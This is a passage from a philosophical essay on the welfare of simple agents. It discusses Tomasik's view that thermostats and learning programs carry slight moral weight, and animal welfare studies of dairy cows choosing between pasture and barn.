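The same problem affects Oesterheld's first formula. Suppose we had given a goal the value 0 when the creature has reached it and −1 when it hasn't. Its preferences would be the same, but its welfare at the cool lamp would be −0.53, −0.25 or −0.44, depending on the reference environment. The change matters a great deal when we decide whether to breed more of these creatures, though not when we decide where to put one that already exists.

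### Choices without feelings

A system that doesn't learn or feel most likely has something like choice-based preferences, if it has any. There are good reasons to give these little or no weight of their own. People with locked-in syndrome can hardly move and so can act on very few choices, but their lives can matter to them as much as anyone's. Their limited power to act seems to have no bearing on how much they can suffer or how much they care.

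We can also imagine the reverse, a being that consciously makes and carries out plans. Nothing feels good or bad to it, and it doesn't believe that anything matters. It is hard to see what it would lose if somebody thwarted its plans. The philosopher Chris Heathwood describes a similar being that, like the chess computer Deep Blue, wins at chess without joy and wouldn't mind losing. He denies that winning benefits it.

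Steadily pursuing a goal may already be a minimal way of treating it as important. If so, the being matters because it has something like a belief about value, and its choices are only evidence of that belief. The light-seeking creature has an even weaker claim to matter, because a choice in this sense has to be voluntary and its movement towards light looks like a reflex. If we counted every tendency to move one way and not another, we would have to count electrons, since they repel each other.

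Tomasik thinks that sentience comes in degrees and that no single step in building a mind introduces everything that matters, so even simple learning programs have some moral importance, though very little. He guesses that a fruit fly, with its 100,000 neurons, might matter thousands of times more than such a program per learning update. But a computer can make thousands of updates in the time a fly takes to make one, so the programs on a student's laptop might matter about as much as one insect.

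He extends this to systems that never learn. A learning program could discover when to switch a heater on, and would then behave just like a thermostat, so it seems odd to care about one and not the other. When a player kills a character in a video game, the character fails at what it was striving for, even if fixed rules produced the striving. He would also care a great deal about an old woman whose brain could no longer learn from rewards. But he notes that this comparison is imperfect, because the woman would presumably still have brain systems that make things feel good or bad to her, and the game character has no obvious equivalent.

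If following fixed rules is enough for a system to have welfare, many things matter morally to some degree, including programs that plan routes and proteins that fold into the shape with the lowest energy. Tomasik accepts this and keeps it manageable by giving simpler systems less moral weight. He thinks a thermostat plausibly counts for more than a chemical bond because it has a display, buttons and a small computer, and that an animal counts for far more still because it has memories and feelings. By his comparison, a billion thermostats that can't reach their set temperature would matter less than a hundred shivering mice.

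These weights limit how much a mistake about a thermostat could matter, but they don't help us find out what the thermostat wants. Even if we give its preferences a tiny weight, we still have to decide whether they concern the room or the heater before we can work out whether an open window thwarts them.

### Natural living and what animals choose

Farmers, zookeepers and pet owners keep millions of animals in surroundings unlike those their ancestors evolved in, so animal welfare scientists have had to face a practical version of this problem. Fraser and colleagues identify three concerns that people have about such animals: that they live natural lives, that they feel well, and that they function well, meaning they are healthy and grow normally. The first concern is close to using the environment the animals evolved in as a standard.

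In its crudest form, the idea is that an animal should perform every behaviour its species performs in the wild. Piglets huddle in the cold and call in distress when separated from their litter, so by this standard a good farm would have to expose them to cold and separate them. Fraser and colleagues suggest thinking of an animal's nature as a set of conditional rules, such as "huddle when cold" and "pant when hot". A pig can then live according to its nature without ever huddling, as long as it can huddle when it needs to. This standard is much better, and it happens to describe an animal by its policy. But Fraser and colleagues still don't think it is sufficient, because an animal in a natural environment can suffer and fall ill when its adaptations are inadequate for the conditions.

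Food companies often advertise natural behaviour as a sign of good welfare. Dawkins (2023), in *Natural Behaviour Is Not Enough*, objects that being caught by a predator is also natural, and that naturalness alone doesn't show whether something matters to the animal. Yeates (2018), in *Naturalness and Animal Welfare*, suggests more modest uses for naturalness: drawing attention to possible suffering, providing a rule of thumb about what is good for animals, or setting a threshold for acceptable treatment.

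Scientists let animals choose to find out what matters to them. Legrand, Von Keyserlingk and Weary (2009), in *Preference and usage of pasture versus free-stall housing by lactating dairy cattle*, tested 25 cows in five groups of five. Each group spent some periods only in a barn, some only on pasture, and some with free access to both. The groups went through each condition three times over 21 days, in temperatures from 9.9 to 28.2 °C and with up to 65 mm of rain a day.

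When the cows could choose, they spent an average of 13.0 hours a day on pasture, mostly at night, and did 69% of their lying down there. They spent less of the day outside when it was hot and humid, which accounted for about 55% of the variation in their daytime use of the pasture. Rain reduced their use of it at night, but accounted for only 12% of the variation. They used the barn especially for feeding, but cows with access to pasture spent an hour a day less eating the barn's feed mixture, and their intake fell by 2.9 kilograms of dry matter a day.

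The cows wanted grass at night and shelter in the heat, so they didn't consistently prefer either the natural place or the comfortable one. They went outside even though it meant eating less of a rich feed. Dawkins describes an experiment in which other cows divided their time differently, heading for pasture 66% of the time at a choice point but spending more time indoors overall. A cow's preference depends on the weather, the season and the time of day, as one would expect if her nature is a set of conditional rules.

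An animal's choice doesn't show how much it cares about what it chose. In *Dairy cows value access to pasture as highly as fresh feed*, von Keyserlingk, Cestari and colleagues (2017) therefore trained 22 cows to push open a weighted gate, and added 7 kilograms each day until the cows gave up. On average, the most a cow would push was 36.9 kilograms for fresh feed after milking and 31.2 kilograms for pasture. With so few cows, the difference could easily be due to chance, but that doesn't establish that cows value the two equally. The experiment does show that cows will work hard to go outside, and hunger doesn't explain this because they had fresh feed in the barn at the time.

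Animals don't always choose what is good for them, so their choices are a limited guide to their welfare. Dawkins points out that the wild ancestors of dogs often went without a kill, so they benefited from eating quickly whenever they could, but the same habit can make a pet dangerously fat. She therefore counts health separately. According to Birch's (2022) summary in *Should animal welfare be defined in terms of consciousness?*, she holds that an animal has good welfare if it is healthy and "has what it wants". He notes that leaving consciousness out of the definition makes welfare easier to measure, but including it better captures why welfare matters.

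Second, a simple choice test can't distinguish a preference from a reflex. Bacteria move towards higher concentrations of some chemicals, and plants grow towards light. Dawkins proposes teaching an animal to press a lever down for a reward, then rewarding it only for pushing the lever up. An animal that switches is pursuing the reward. The light-seeking creature would pick the lamp in every choice test but would fail this one because it doesn't learn. The best evidence about what animals value is therefore unavailable for agents that don't learn, whose goals are the hardest to determine.

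We may still be able to help such an agent by changing its surroundings so that its possible goals no longer conflict. The moonlit field offers the creature both light and sky, and gives it more welfare than the cool lamp whichever reference environment we use. If a town turns off the lights behind a beach, turtle hatchlings can both head for the brighter horizon and reach the sea, so nobody has to decide which of the two they wanted.

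Natural living is a poor definition of welfare but a useful guide to it, perhaps because an animal that reaches its immediate goals in its ancestral surroundings is likely to reach its more distant ones too. For example, selection favoured moving towards light in places where light led to safety. But selection only required this to happen often enough for the animals to reproduce, and the same surroundings contained the predators, parasites and hungry winters from which a barn protects a cow.
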